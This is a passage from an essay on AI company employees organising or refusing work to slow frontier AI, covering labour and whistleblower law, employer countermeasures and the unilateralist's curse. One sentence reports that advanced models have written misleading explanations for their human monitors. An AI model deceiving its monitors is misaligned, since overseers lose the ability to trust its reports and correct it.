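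This conditional pledge involves only two groups and one design, so it would be far easier to arrange than a general stoppage at seven developers. The groups could also talk to each other, while the signers of a sealed pledge could only watch the totals. But OpenAI's staff would be making the harder promise, because they would have to refuse now, while Anthropic's would only have to strike later if something happened. Alexander admits that Meta or DeepSeek could still build the design, and that the arrangement might be on the edge of what the law allows.

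He also has more modest uses in mind for a staff body. It could press companies to meet a fixed deadline for giving outside evaluators the access they promised in September. It could also make executives' promises more credible, because staff would notice and object if executives broke them.

He suggests starting with the automation of AI research, which threatens researchers' jobs and could attract people who don't worry about extinction. Events at Meta give this some support. In *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026), a Meta employee in London says that until recently most colleagues accepted "high pay, chance of layoff, fair deal". They became interested in a union after the company began recording their mouse movements and keystrokes to train AI, moved thousands of people to AI teams, and laid off about 10% of its workforce. The employee thought 500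 members would be enough for recognition. A union built on such grievances would be larger than one built on worry about extinction, but its members might settle for better treatment without challenging how the models are developed.

### Should worried staff resign or stay?

Organising inside a company only makes sense if people who object to its work stay there, and many think they should leave. Alexander calls their view SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". On this view, a company that takes the danger seriously should stop even if its competitors don't, and its worried employees should quit.

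In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Zvi summarises Alexander's argument for staying at AI companies. Alexander thinks a global pause would be best but probably won't happen. Without one, the outcome may depend on whether the most careful companies are ahead and have enough people who care about controlling what they build. He argues that staff who leave to promote a pause weaken those companies in the situation where they matter most. Zvi rejects Alexander's conclusion but calls his doubt about a global pause the strongest point in Alexander's essay.

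An earlier, simpler version of this case appears in the replies to *Do you work at an AI lab?*, an appeal to staff to quit. One commenter argues that a lab would probably replace anyone who left with someone almost as good at research who cared much less about the danger, so it would be better to stay until many colleagues were ready to demand a pause together. The commenter doesn't say how anyone would know when enough colleagues were ready, and if each worried employee waits for the others, that might never happen.

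The best reply is that staff who stay usually help the developer. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues that most safety research at these companies makes further scaling possible or excuses it, without solving the hard problems, and that the pressure to advance distorts the judgement of everyone who works there. Zvi says that "somebody else would do it" is a bad excuse for building something that might kill everyone. Vitalik Buterin (2026), who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, goes further in *Contra Scott on SURA*. He thinks Alexander's fallback plan is equivalent to openly racing for dominance, since both rest on the belief that the right people should get there first.

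Another practical advantage of resignation is that everyone can see it. Outsiders can't tell whether an employee who stays is organising her colleagues or just wants to keep her salary, and she may not be entirely sure of her own motives.

Much of the disagreement is about scale. Zvi accepts that Alexander's fallback would suffer if every worried person left every company, but thinks the effect of one more resignation is unclear. Zvi and Alexander could both be right. Anthropic lost one researcher when Coxon left, and the departure led many others to speak. The fiftieth such resignation would still mean losing a researcher, but would get less attention.

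Whether to stay and wait for a mass refusal also depends on the person's job. Someone who makes models more capable contributes daily to the outcome she fears, so waiting is hard to justify unless she is helping to bring the refusal about. The case for staying seems much stronger for people who test models or investigate incidents, as long as managers act on their findings.

Some people recommend a third course, which is to stay, openly refuse the harmful work, and let the company decide what to do. A little evidence from politics supports this. Pinckney and Trilling (2024) studied how people inside important institutions responded when elected governments weakened democracy, and found that refusing to cooperate succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 33% for speaking out. The study had few cases, and people may be more willing to refuse when they already expect to win. The finding also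 may not apply to companies, which can give the work to somebody else.

### How employers can weaken a joint refusal

A developer's cheapest response to a refusal is often to pay people to stay. The hypothetical developer with 40 key staff needs any 11 of them, and losing 30 would cost it $600 million over 12 weeks. Paying 11 people $5 million each to keep working would cost $55 million. The developer could start with the least worried, because it doesn't need to persuade the leaders of the refusal. Even if all 40 found out and demanded the same, the total of $200 million would be a third of the cost of the stoppage.

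Managers can also reassign people who refuse. An engineer who won't work on a new model might get a pleasant job on another team, which may be all she asked for. But she can then no longer stop anything by refusing, and her old teammates lose the person most likely to speak up.

Restricting what people know has a similar effect. If only 12 of the 40 have seen a worrying test result, the other 28 have no particular reason to refuse. Companies have good reasons for secrecy, such as preventing theft of the model weights, so staff can't assume that it is aimed at them. Secrecy also makes organising riskier. Alexander warns that companies check how often each employee opened a document that later leaked. But secrecy also disadvantages the employer, because the 12 who know become harder to replace.

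An employer's concessions work best when they satisfy the people who would protest first. If staff had the same thresholds as Granovetter's original crowd, an employer that satisfied the one person willing to protest alone (a threshold of 0) would face no protest from the other 99, however unhappy they were. A manager who can't identify that person might offer everyone something modest, such as an outside review. This could backfire by teaching staff that pressure works. After OpenAI's president dropped the rest of his political donation, employees had some reason to think their next complaint would also get results.

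Firing an objector removes someone who might have acted first and makes everyone else more cautious. It can also make her a martyr, so a company may prefer to sideline her and wait for a better reason to fire her. Colleagues then have to guess why she was fired. CNN (2026) reported in February that OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed letting ChatGPT produce pornographic content. The company accused her of discriminating against a male employee and said that her dismissal had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. She called the accusation "absolutely false". Whether colleagues saw her dismissal as a warning against objecting depended on whose account they believed. OpenAI dismissed three more safety researchers that October, which left its staff with the same uncertainty.

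## What does the law protect when AI staff refuse work?

American law gives much stronger protection to people who stop work together over their own working conditions than to people who stop because they think a product would harm the public. Refusing work for the second reason is usually legal, but most private employees in the US work "at will", which means an employer can dismiss them for almost any reason, including a refusal to do the job.

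The main exception comes from the National Labor Relations Act of 1935. It gives employees the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection", and a company that fires someone for doing so may have to take her back and pay her lost wages. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the agency that received the Google protesters' complaints, enforces the Act.

### Which staff the Act covers

The Act covers professionals, however well paid, but leaves out supervisors. A supervisor uses her own judgement in exercising powers such as hiring, disciplining, assigning or directing other employees. A research lead who decides which colleagues work on which experiments may be one, even if she spends most of her week writing code. Someone who directs only AI agents presumably keeps her protection, because the agents aren't employees. In *NLRB v. Bell Aerospace* (1974) the Supreme Court also excluded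 managerial employees, who make and carry out company policy. That surely rules out a chief scientist and might rule out a senior researcher who decides how the company will train its next model. So the Act may not cover some of the people who would be hardest to replace.

Staff at xAI may have a different problem, because SpaceX has bought the company. Labor Relations Update's *NLRB Relinquishes Jurisdiction Over SpaceX, Abandoning Yearslong Legal Battle* (2026) reports that the NLRB dropped a case brought by engineers whom SpaceX had fired. Another agency had decided that SpaceX falls under the Railway Labor Act, which covers railways and airlines, because "space transport includes air travel". That law makes employees go through lengthy mediation before they can strike over a new contract. Fox Business' *NLRB dismisses SpaceX case over fired engineers, signals no future enforcement action*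 mentions the xAI purchase, but neither agency seems to have decided which law applies to xAI's researchers.

### What they may object to

In January 1959, seven of the eight machinists on the day shift at an aluminium plant in Baltimore went home without permission because the furnace was broken and it was 11°F outside. They had no union and had made no specific demand, and the company fired them. In *National Labor Relations Board v. Washington Aluminum Co* (1962), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an order to reinstate them with back pay. The court also held that staff with a grievance about their working conditions don't have to prove that walking out was reasonable.

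Employees may also act on matters outside their own workplace. In *Eastex, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court protected employees at a Texas paper mill who distributed a newsletter criticising a presidential veto of a higher minimum wage, even though they already earned more than that wage. The court confirmed that employees may support the staff of other companies and appeal to lawmakers, but added that the connection to their own interests can become too "attenuated" for protection. In a footnote, it suggested that economic pressure may deserve less protection than speech when the employer has no control over the subject. Employees might therefore be protected if they petition Congress about an issue but not if they strike over it.

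AI researchers who warn the public face more risk from *National Labor Relations Board v. Local Union No. 1229* (1953), usually called *Jefferson Standard*. In that case, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a television station in Charlotte, North Carolina, could fire nine technicians for disloyalty. During a contract dispute in 1949, the technicians had handed out 5,000 leaflets that attacked the station's programmes and asked whether it considered Charlotte a second-class city, but did not mention the dispute. The Board had found that they claimed "to speak as experts, in the interest of consumers and the public at large". Researchers who warn that their employer's model is dangerous generally speak in the same way.

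Mentioning the labour dispute doesn't always protect workers. In 2017 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against sandwich-shop workers who wanted paid sick leave and had put up posters suggesting that sick employees might be making customers' food. OnLabor's *Loyalty Tests* criticises another appeals court for letting a power company fire a union's lead negotiator over his testimony to a state legislature.

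The recent case closest to the AI disputes arose in 2024, when Microsoft fired two employees who had held a protest at its headquarters against its cloud contracts with the Israeli government. The employees' side argued that the contracts could damage Microsoft's reputation, then its finances and eventually their pay. In the NLRB's *Microsoft Corporation, 19-CA-364190 (Advice closing email)* (2026), the agency's lawyers found this connection too weak. They added that efforts to influence a company's product or overall direction fall outside the Act, even if they also affect its finances. That would leave most demands about whether to release a model unprotected. Such advice doesn't bind the Board, but Barnes & Thornburg's *Loosening the Reins* (2026) says lawyers generally treat it as authoritative.

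Staff who protest for mixed motives have a better chance of protection. Under a 2024 Board decision, a protest is still protected if improving working conditions is one of its objectives, even when other objectives matter more. Bass, Berry & Sims' *NLRB Advice Memo Clears Employer In Political Protest Firings* (2026) reports that the decision still stood in October, but that the NLRB's general counsel wants the Board to overturn it.

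The Board is already applying the test strictly. In August it held that Whole Foods could discipline employees for wearing "Black Lives Matter" clothing because they had not shown a sufficient link between the clothing and their working conditions, according to Morgan Lewis' *NLRB Holds Whole Foods Lawfully Prohibited Employees from Wearing ‘Black Lives Matter’* (2026). Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts* reports that the Board's enlarged Republican majority has begun to reverse precedents.

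### How they may refuse

Staff who refuse work for a protected reason can still lose their protection because of how they refuse. A complete walkout is the safest way. Declining some tasks while doing others is a partial strike, which the Act generally doesn't protect. OnLabor's *NFL Anthem Protests Highlight Another Flaw in Labor Law* explains the Board's argument that strikers must accept a loss of pay and the risk of replacement, and can't stay on the payroll while choosing which work to do. In OnLabor's view, this states a conclusion without giving a reason for it.

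The rule discourages the kind of refusal that is least disruptive for everyone. The nine Google engineers who declined to build the air gap stayed in their jobs and presumably did their other work, but Google could probably have fired them lawfully.

Repeated short strikes are also risky. The NLRB tells employees that it doesn't protect "a plan to strike, return to work, and strike again", though Landry (2016) argues that the law makes it hard to tell when repeated strikes lose protection. The one-day stoppage suggested earlier to test a conditional pledge might therefore weaken the legal position of a longer one that followed. Employees who occupy the workplace while refusing to work have no protection. Strikers must also take reasonable precautions against sudden, serious damage to the employer's property, so engineers should probably not walk out during a security emergency.

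Workers who take part in a protected strike may not get their jobs back at once. In *NLRB v. Mackay Radio* (1938), a company kept its San Francisco office running during a strike by bringing in radio operators from other cities. The Supreme Court said the company could let the replacements stay. Under later rulings, replaced strikers who offer to return go on a list for suitable vacancies. An employer can't permanently replace workers who strike over its violations of labour law, such as firing an organiser.

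Section 502 of the Taft-Hartley Act also protects employees who stop work in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions". The Act doesn't count this as a strike, so the company can't permanently replace them as strikers. But the danger has to be at their own place of employment, and in *Gateway Coal* (1974) the Supreme Court required objective evidence of it. The provision could help a biologist whose employer asked her to test a model's instructions on a live pathogen without proper containment. It wouldn't cover a researcher who refuses work because she thinks the model will help a stranger make that pathogen at home, since that danger is outside her workplace.

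### What happened to the Google complaints

The dismissed Nimbus protesters have not had a ruling. In May 2026, the NLRB's docket for *Google, LLC* (2024), a case whose charge matches theirs in date and subject, still listed the case as open and showed nothing except the original charge, filed just over two years earlier. HR NEWS knew of no reported outcome by late October.

If the Board follows its lawyers' reasoning about Microsoft, the protesters will probably lose, because they also objected mainly to a contract with Israel. Any who occupied offices instead of working also used a form of protest that the law doesn't protect. Employees who say they never entered the buildings have a better argument on that point, but their reason for protesting would still count against them.

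An earlier group did somewhat better. Google fired five people in 2019 after they had led protests and tried to organise colleagues. One of them, Laurence Berland, had criticised the company's work for US Customs and Border Protection. TRT World's *US to accuse Google for unlawfully monitoring workers* reported that the NLRB would bring a case on only some of their allegations. Berland's part ended in a settlement, according to Peters's *Google settles with worker allegedly fired for his workplace activism*, so it didn't establish whether the law protects workers who protest against a customer.

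### Testing Scott Alexander's claims

Scott Alexander's plan for staff organisations relies partly on this law. He is right that two employees can act together without a recognised union, but on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, he describes protected activity too broadly, as anything "vaguely labor-activism-shaped". The activity must also have a protected purpose. Employees in both cases acted together, but the machinists in Baltimore had such a purpose and the protesters at Microsoft did not.

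He also argues that many safety issues are workplace issues too. This argument is strong for protecting whistleblowers from dismissal, which is plainly about employment. It might hold for the staffing of a safety team, if the team's members complain about their own workload. It is weak for outside audits, which are mostly about the product. His best example is the automation of researchers' own jobs, although the company could reply that a demand to slow research on automation is an attempt to run the business. He concedes that researchers probably can't win by arguing that human extinction would harm their working conditions.

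Alexander is slightly too pessimistic when he says companies can replace strikers and then fire them because their jobs are filled. Those strikers should go on the list for vacancies, and a place on it may be valuable at a fast-growing company. He is right that staff can strike without legal protection and rely on being hard to replace. They would have no legal protection, though, if they turned out to be easier to replace than they thought.

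His claim about antitrust law is harder to judge. He says that deals between unions get less antitrust scrutiny than deals between companies, so staff at OpenAI and Anthropic could jointly refuse to build a design even if their employers couldn't lawfully agree to avoid it. Congress exempted much union activity in the Clayton Act of 1914 and later laws. In *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941), the Supreme Court limited the exemption to unions that act in their own interest and don't combine with non-labour groups. Four years later, in *Allen Bradley*, it ruled against an electricians' union that had joined with employers to keep competitors out of New York.

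A promise not to build a certain kind of model fits the exemption poorly because it concerns a product rather than pay or working conditions. The fit is even worse if the promise looks like what Alexander calls a "nod-and-wink deal" between the two chief executives. Staff who acted independently and gained nothing commercially could argue that they were making a political protest rather than restraining trade. No court seems to have decided a case like this.

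A formal union also takes on legal risks. In 1980 American dockworkers refused to handle Soviet cargo after the invasion of Afghanistan. In two cases in 1982, the Supreme Court held that a federal judge couldn't order them back to work while an arbitrator considered the matter. But it also held that their refusal was an illegal secondary boycott, meaning one that puts pressure on businesses outside the dispute, so an importer could seek damages. An AI union that refused to serve a military customer for political reasons might face a similar claim.

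### Reporting a danger and refusing to take part

Whistleblower laws cover dangers to the public that labour law mostly does not, but they generally protect people for passing on information. An employee who reports a dangerous model and then declines to work on it may be protected only for reporting it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Staff can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. These protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing or managing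 the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who works on pretraining might not qualify.

SB 53 may strengthen an existing right to refuse work, though it doesn't create a new one. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees who refuse to take part in something that would break the law, and SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If managers decided to skip a biological-weapons test that the framework requires before every release, staff who refused to help with that release could argue that they were refusing to break the law. Refusing would be riskier than reporting the plan. An employee who reports it needs only reasonable cause to believe that it is unlawful, but a California appeals court held in 2019 that an employee who refuses must show that the activity would actually have broken the law.

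The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover many more people. It would protect staff who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law or a substantial and specific danger to public safety, and would let them take their case to the Labor Department and then to court. It too focuses on reporting. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the session ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

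In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive has expressly applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects people who reasonably believe what they report, and lets them go to the authorities without telling their employer first. They can go to the press only in narrower circumstances, such as when the public is in imminent danger. A worker who thinks a lawful model is too dangerous may have no breach to report, and the directive gives her no general right to stop working on it.

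Employees are still bound by confidentiality during a dispute. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act lets them disclose trade secrets in confidence to officials or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, but not to colleagues at a rival developer who are deciding whether to join a strike. Barnes & Thornburg describes an NLRB case in which an employee lost protection by posting a password-protected link to an internal meeting where people discussed sensitive information. In another, described by CDF Labor Law (2026), an employee who secretly recorded a supervisor failed to show that the recording served any group purpose. Organisers can discuss their own pay and conditions much more safely than test results.

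People who resign may face limits on where they work next. Reed Smith's *NLRB Retreats on Non-Competes* (2026) reports that the NLRB's general counsel no longer thinks non-compete agreements generally interfere with employees' rights under the National Labor Relations Act. But nearly all non-competes are unenforceable in California, which is one reason researchers there can threaten to join a competitor.

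### Staff on visas

Foreign employees have the same right to strike under the National Labor Relations Act, and federal rules say that taking part in a strike does not by itself end a worker's H-1B status. The 60-day limit starts when the worker loses the job. A visa holder's position therefore depends heavily on whether the strike is protected. If it isn't, she could be dismissed and lose her right to stay long before she could challenge the dismissal.

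The visa rules also make strikers slightly harder to replace. A company that sponsors a new H-1B worker must declare that there is no strike in that occupation at that workplace. It can still hire Americans or transfer existing staff.

### The law for DeepMind's staff in London

British law gives partial refusals more protection but requires much more procedure. Strikers normally break their employment contracts, but they are protected from dismissal if a union properly organises the action over a trade dispute. The law defines this as a dispute between workers and their own employer that is "wholly or mainly" about matters such as pay, duties, discipline or working conditions. A strike to make Google drop its military contracts would probably fail this test.

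DeepMind staff have already demanded an individual right to refuse such work, which might put them in a stronger legal position. In 1977 BBC technicians threatened to block a broadcast of the FA Cup final to apartheid South Africa, and the Court of Appeal held that this was not a trade dispute. But one of the judges, Lord Denning, suggested that it could have been one if they had first asked for a contract term excusing them from such broadcasts. In a later case Lord Cross, another senior judge, warned that a union can't turn an unrelated dispute into one about employment just by demanding a new contract term. Parliament has also narrowed the definition of a trade dispute since 1977. The union would have to convince a court that its members mainly wanted control over their own duties, and its other demands, such as an end to all Israeli and American military use, would count against it.

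The union must also hold a postal ballot and give notice. In February 2026, the Employment Rights Act 2025 cut the notice period from 14 days to 10 and made a successful vote valid for 12 months instead of six. The Act also removed a 12-week limit on strikers' protection from dismissal. The government put off its plan to abolish the rule that at least half of eligible members must vote.

Unlike in the US, union members can decline particular tasks and keep this protection if there has been a valid ballot. The employer can respond by refusing to accept partial work and withholding all their pay. The quiet research strikes that DeepMind staff considered would not have been protected without a ballot. Sympathy strikes are unlawful too, so DeepMind staff couldn't lawfully stop work to support Anthropic staff.

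A union doesn't need recognition to call a strike, but an employer must bargain with a union once it is recognised. Under the old rules, a union seeking recognition needed both a majority of the votes and the support of 40% of all the workers it wanted to represent. The unions asked to represent roughly 1,000 DeepMind staff, so they would have needed about 400 votes in favour. The 2025 Act removes the 40% requirement, so a majority of the votes is enough.

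Britain also has a broader safety rule than section 502. Employees can claim unfair dismissal if an employer fires them for taking appropriate steps to protect themselves "or other persons" from a danger they reasonably believe is serious and imminent. In *Masiak v City Restaurants* (1999), a chef had refused to cook chicken that he thought unfit to eat, and an appeal tribunal held that "other persons" could include the public. A researcher could make the same argument about a model due for release tomorrow, but she would probably struggle to show that the danger was imminent, because it would depend on what users later did with the model.

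### Ten researchers and a release

Suppose ten researchers in California refuse to prepare a model for release. None is a supervisor, and they have no union and no contract that forbids strikes. The table shows how the law would probably apply, depending on why and how they refuse.

| Their reason | All ten walk out | They stay and decline only the release work |
|---|---|---|
| The schedule requires 80-hour weeks | Protected from dismissal, but the company may replace them permanently | Probably an unprotected partial strike |
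| The model will automate their jobs | Arguable; the company will say they are trying to control the product | Probably unprotected |
| The model could help someone make a biological weapon | Probably unprotected | Probably unprotected |
| The release would break the company's published safety framework | Possibly protected by California law, though they are refusing lawful work too | Probably protected by California law if the violation is real |

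Researchers with a complaint about their hours are therefore safer stopping all work, while those asked to do something illegal are safer refusing only that task. A group that objects to both the hours and the biological risk might be able to rely on the 2024 rule on mixed motives if the complaint about hours is genuine. If the Board overturned that rule before deciding their case, they could lose.

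If one of the ten also tells the attorney general about the biological risk, SB 53 may protect her from punishment for the report, provided she works on such risks. The company could still fire her for refusing the release work, and a court might have to decide whether the real reason was the refusal or the report. Her report would not protect the other nine.

In London, the same ten people would need a union ballot and a dispute mainly about their own work to strike lawfully. A dispute over an 80-hour week would clearly qualify, while one over the biological risk would not, though any of them could try the argument the chef used. The ballot would take time and the strike would need a further 10 days' notice, so the company might release the model before the strike could lawfully begin.

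## Should a group of specialists be able to stop a deployment?

Most people would agree that a researcher may decline to build something she thinks could kill people, even if she loses her job. Stopping a deployment is harder to justify, because the group also decides for the colleagues who wanted to go ahead, the company that owns the model and everyone who would have used it.

One argument for letting specialists stop a deployment is that they often see a model's dangers before outsiders can. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a letter signed in 2024, says that without effective government oversight of AI companies, current and former employees are "among the few people who can hold them accountable", according to the text in VentureBeat. It adds that whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, whereas many of the risks that worried the signatories were not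 yet regulated.

California and the European Union have since passed laws that help a little, but the companies' own promises seem to have become weaker. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covers a July report by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI. The report's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+.

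Older professions expect their members to put the public first. *Responsibility and Creativity in Engineering* describes rules that put public health and safety before client confidentiality, and *Inspiring Others to Ethical Action*, from the American mechanical engineers' society ASME, links whistleblowing to the duty in the engineers' code to protect public welfare. Knowledge can create a duty too. In a study of corporate responsibility that Santa Clara University uses for teaching, Simon, Powers and Gunnemann list conditions under which people must act to prevent harm to others. One is "proximity", which depends largely on whether they know about the danger. AI researchers who have read the test results meet this condition, but no body licenses them, so they can't point to a professional rule as the Californian anaesthesiologists could.

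Another argument, which doesn't depend on specialists being wise, is that harmful projects usually need many people to cooperate. In *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, an extract from his best-known book, the philosopher John Rawls writes that if enough people refuse to fight in an unjust war, continuing it may become impossible. He thought a general willingness to resist was especially necessary because people tend to defer to their government's decision to go to war. Employees may defer to their managers in a similar way. But a project that needs everyone's cooperation is easier to stop whether or not it is harmful.

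### Nobody elected them

Researchers at frontier developers do not answer to voters, and they are much richer than most of the people their decisions affect. Curi writes that any deal the companies make with the Trump administration, with one another or internationally will have to be acceptable to their top scientists. If an elected government and a company agree on something lawful, it is not obvious why a few hundred employees should be able to prevent it.

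The best reply to the objection that nobody elected the specialists is that nobody elected the executives either. Marcus (2026) complains in *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking* that political dysfunction has left decisions about releases to chief executives "with enormous financial conflicts of interest". Taking power away from staff would leave it with those executives and wouldn't give the public any more say.

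Refusal by specialist staff works well as a check on an ordinary commercial release, which no public body has approved, but less well when the government wants the deployment. Staff who blocked a military use that Congress had debated and authorised would need a much better reason than staff who blocked a new chatbot.

Specialists also have interests of their own. One commenter on *Do you work at an AI lab?* liked the idea of a union but worried that it would put salaries ahead of the risk of extinction. El Cronista's *La iniciativa de seguridad de los líderes de IA provoca divisiones internas* reports that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in September 2026 that development should slow down, but feared that this might put their own work at risk.

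That fear, like the value of their shares, mostly discourages staff from refusing. A refusal that costs them money is therefore better evidence of a real danger than one that protects their money. Researchers who refuse to automate their own jobs deserve more suspicion than those who hold up a release that would have made them richer. The 2023 revolt at OpenAI protected the employees' financial stakes, so it is weak evidence of how well staff judge danger.

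### How often would they be wrong?

Suppose 50 specialists understand a new model that is in fact safe to deploy, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it harmful. The chance that all 50 judge it correctly is 0.95^50, or about 8%. If any one specialist could stop the deployment, they would therefore block a safe model like this one about 92% of the time.

If stopping it takes ten specialists, the chance of a mistaken stop falls to about 0.016%, or one in 6,300.

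*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the general problem that arises when each member of a group can take some action alone. The person who most overestimates the action's value decides for everyone, so the group acts too often, even if all its members are unbiased and want only the common good.

In their model, each person's estimate is the true value of the action plus a random error, and anyone whose estimate is positive goes ahead. If the true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, each person has a 16% chance of thinking the action worthwhile. With four people, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%. The same arithmetic applies when any one member can block something good, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can by vetoing a resolution. If a deployment's true value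 were one standard deviation above zero, four specialists with individual vetoes would block it about half the time.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people who can each act alone should share what they know, discount their own judgement, or accept a group decision they disagree with. In one version of their model, such a person should act only if the value of acting looks higher than 0.54 standard deviations when there are two such people, and higher than 1 when there are four. Applied to a veto, this means that the more colleagues could have stopped a deployment and haven't, the worse it should look before one specialist stops it alone. At an AI company, however, those colleagues may be silent because they are afraid, in which case their silence is weak evidence about the AI system.

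A majority vote also does well in the model. A refusal that works only if many people join is already a crude vote, so the curse is a weak objection to collective refusal, though it is a good reason not to give every specialist a veto.

All this assumes that the specialists make mistakes independently, which colleagues at one company rarely do. Suppose all 50 specialists read the result of the same safety test, which gives a false alarm for one in ten safe models. Each specialist has a 40% chance of judging a safe model harmful after a false alarm, and a 1.1% chance otherwise. Each is still wrong 5% of the time overall, but ten or more of them will wrongly object about 10% of the time, some 600 times as often as if their mistakes were independent.

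A high threshold also misses real dangers. Suppose the model is dangerous, but each specialist has only a 20% chance of both noticing this and being willing to refuse. The table shows what happens at different thresholds, again assuming that the specialists notice independently.

| Refusals needed, out of 50 | Safe model stopped (independent mistakes) | Safe model stopped (shared test) | Dangerous model stopped |
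|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 49% | Over 99.9% |
| 5 | 10% | 10% | 98% |
| 10 | 0.016% | 10% | 56% |
| 15 | Under 0.0001% | 9.5% | 6% |

Raising the threshold from 5 to 15 signatures gives almost no protection against the shared mistake, but it makes the group miss nearly every real danger. If the specialists share most of their information, checking that information would be better than demanding more signatures.

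Specialists at AI companies do seem to share many of the influences on their judgement. According to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), researchers at several companies discussed Jacob Coxon's resignation in office channels, encrypted chats and private dinners, and some joked that they had lost count of their group chats about safety. Ten objections from members of one such chat may contain little more information than one objection. Colleagues are also under a common pressure from their employer, usually to go ahead, because the value of everyone's shares depends on the same products.

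Specialists tend to share some beliefs even before they are hired. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people never learn to do something because they already think it is a bad idea, so a vote among those who can do it leans towards doing it. Many people who think frontier AI is too dangerous to build presumably never apply to a frontier developer.

Shared information can also be falsely reassuring. Advanced models have reportedly written misleading explanations for their human monitors. If all 50 specialists believe one of these explanations, even a rule that lets a single specialist stop the deployment won't help.

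*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that the curse does more good than harm, drawing on the original paper's concession that history doesn't clearly favour conformity. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes of such mavericks better than their failures. They also allow that the curse can be useful where something else already makes people too reluctant to act alone. Staff at AI companies seem to be in that position, since they have a great deal to lose by refusing, so it might be a mistake to teach them to distrust their own objections as well.

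### If somebody else does the work

A refusal may change only who does the work. Suppose a careful engineer would find 18 of the 20 serious faults in a model before its release, and her replacement would find 14. If she refuses, four more faults reach the public, unless the delay or publicity leads someone else to find them. If the company uses the delay only to look for a replacement, her refusal makes the release more dangerous.

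The objection is much weaker for an engineer who makes the model more capable. A worse replacement would mostly slow that work down, though the replacement might also miss warning signs that the engineer would have reported.

Delay is most valuable when something useful will happen in the meantime. Two weeks may be enough for outsiders to repeat a worrying test or for software companies to fix weaknesses the model has found in their products. If nobody plans to use the time, the delay only postpones the release of the same model.

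Outsiders can also learn something from a refusal. In the replies to *Do you work at an AI lab?*, one person warns that a strike at that time would only get people fired. Another answers that a company couldn't fire even a small group of well-paid researchers because it would look terrible. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 suggests that bad publicity doesn't always deter a company, although those three hadn't refused any work.

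A specialist's warning can become public even if she loses her job, as Coxon's resignation showed. Her stated reason for refusing probably matters more than whether she keeps her job. If a model failed a particular test, a regulator knows what to ask the company for, but if her reason is that AI is moving too fast, the regulator learns only that she shares a worry thousands of people have already expressed.

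Some reasons for refusing don't depend on what the refusal achieves. Rawls thought a soldier could disobey a plainly criminal order because of his duty not to become "the agent of grave injustice and evil to another", and that duty holds whether or not the next soldier obeys. An engineer could give the same reason for refusing to work on a model she expects to kill people. This justifies her in not taking part, but doesn't give her a right to stop the others.

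### If a rival gains

Axios has described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by continuing, whatever the others do, though all of them might prefer that everyone slow down. A refusal at one company could then let a less careful competitor take the lead. Worried researchers tend to gather at companies with a reputation for safety, so those companies may be the most likely to lose time.

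How far a refusal sets a company back depends on what the staff refuse to do. A company three months ahead of its competitors can delay a release by two weeks and still be ahead. It may not lose two weeks of research, because its staff can keep developing the next model. But if the staff refuse to train any new model for a year, the company will probably fall behind.

Whether specialists should be able to stop a deployment also depends on where the danger comes from. It helps for a careful company to lead if the worry is that a dictator will get a powerful model first, but the public gains nothing from that company releasing the model first if the worry is that nobody can control it.

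Staff might also refuse at several companies at once. The Irish Times reports that Sam Altman told OpenAI's employees in September that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal until there were widely recognised safety standards, and that Demis Hassabis, by then chair of Google DeepMind, also backed the call for slower progress. Executives who say they would slow down if their competitors did have little basis for objecting if staff make that happen. They could still object that the slowdown doesn't extend to China, and there is no good answer to this objection if a long stoppage leaves out capable developers there.

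### A movement of displaced workers

A much larger group of workers might succeed where specialists can't. In *Automation and its Discontents* (*Philosophy of AI*, 2025), Sterri and Skjelbred argue that worker movements may be the most promising route to a lasting international ban on frontier AI research. They mean workers who lose their jobs to AI or expect to, few of whom would ever have worked for an AI developer.

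The paper responds to the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, who argued that preventing small AI accidents could make the public complacent and a ban less likely. They suggested allowing accidents to happen and using them to win support. Sterri and Skjelbred think this is ethically doubtful and unreliable. The industry can describe an accident as a fault it has fixed, and a really dangerous system might behave well until it was too powerful to stop.

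Mass unemployment would be harder to explain away. If AI displaced workers quickly in many countries, unions could demand a ban together, perhaps with support from struggling small businesses. Sterri and Skjelbred stress that the job losses have to happen quickly. If jobs disappear slowly, governments can calm people with small concessions, and workers may blame themselves for failing to learn new skills.

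They therefore conclude that people who want a ban might for now have to support faster automation and oppose measures that soften it, such as labour protections, taxes on AI or a universal basic income. They admit that this is "at the very least, ethically dubious", and warn that mass unemployment could strengthen authoritarian movements, increase the number of skilled people willing to misuse AI and raise the risk of war.

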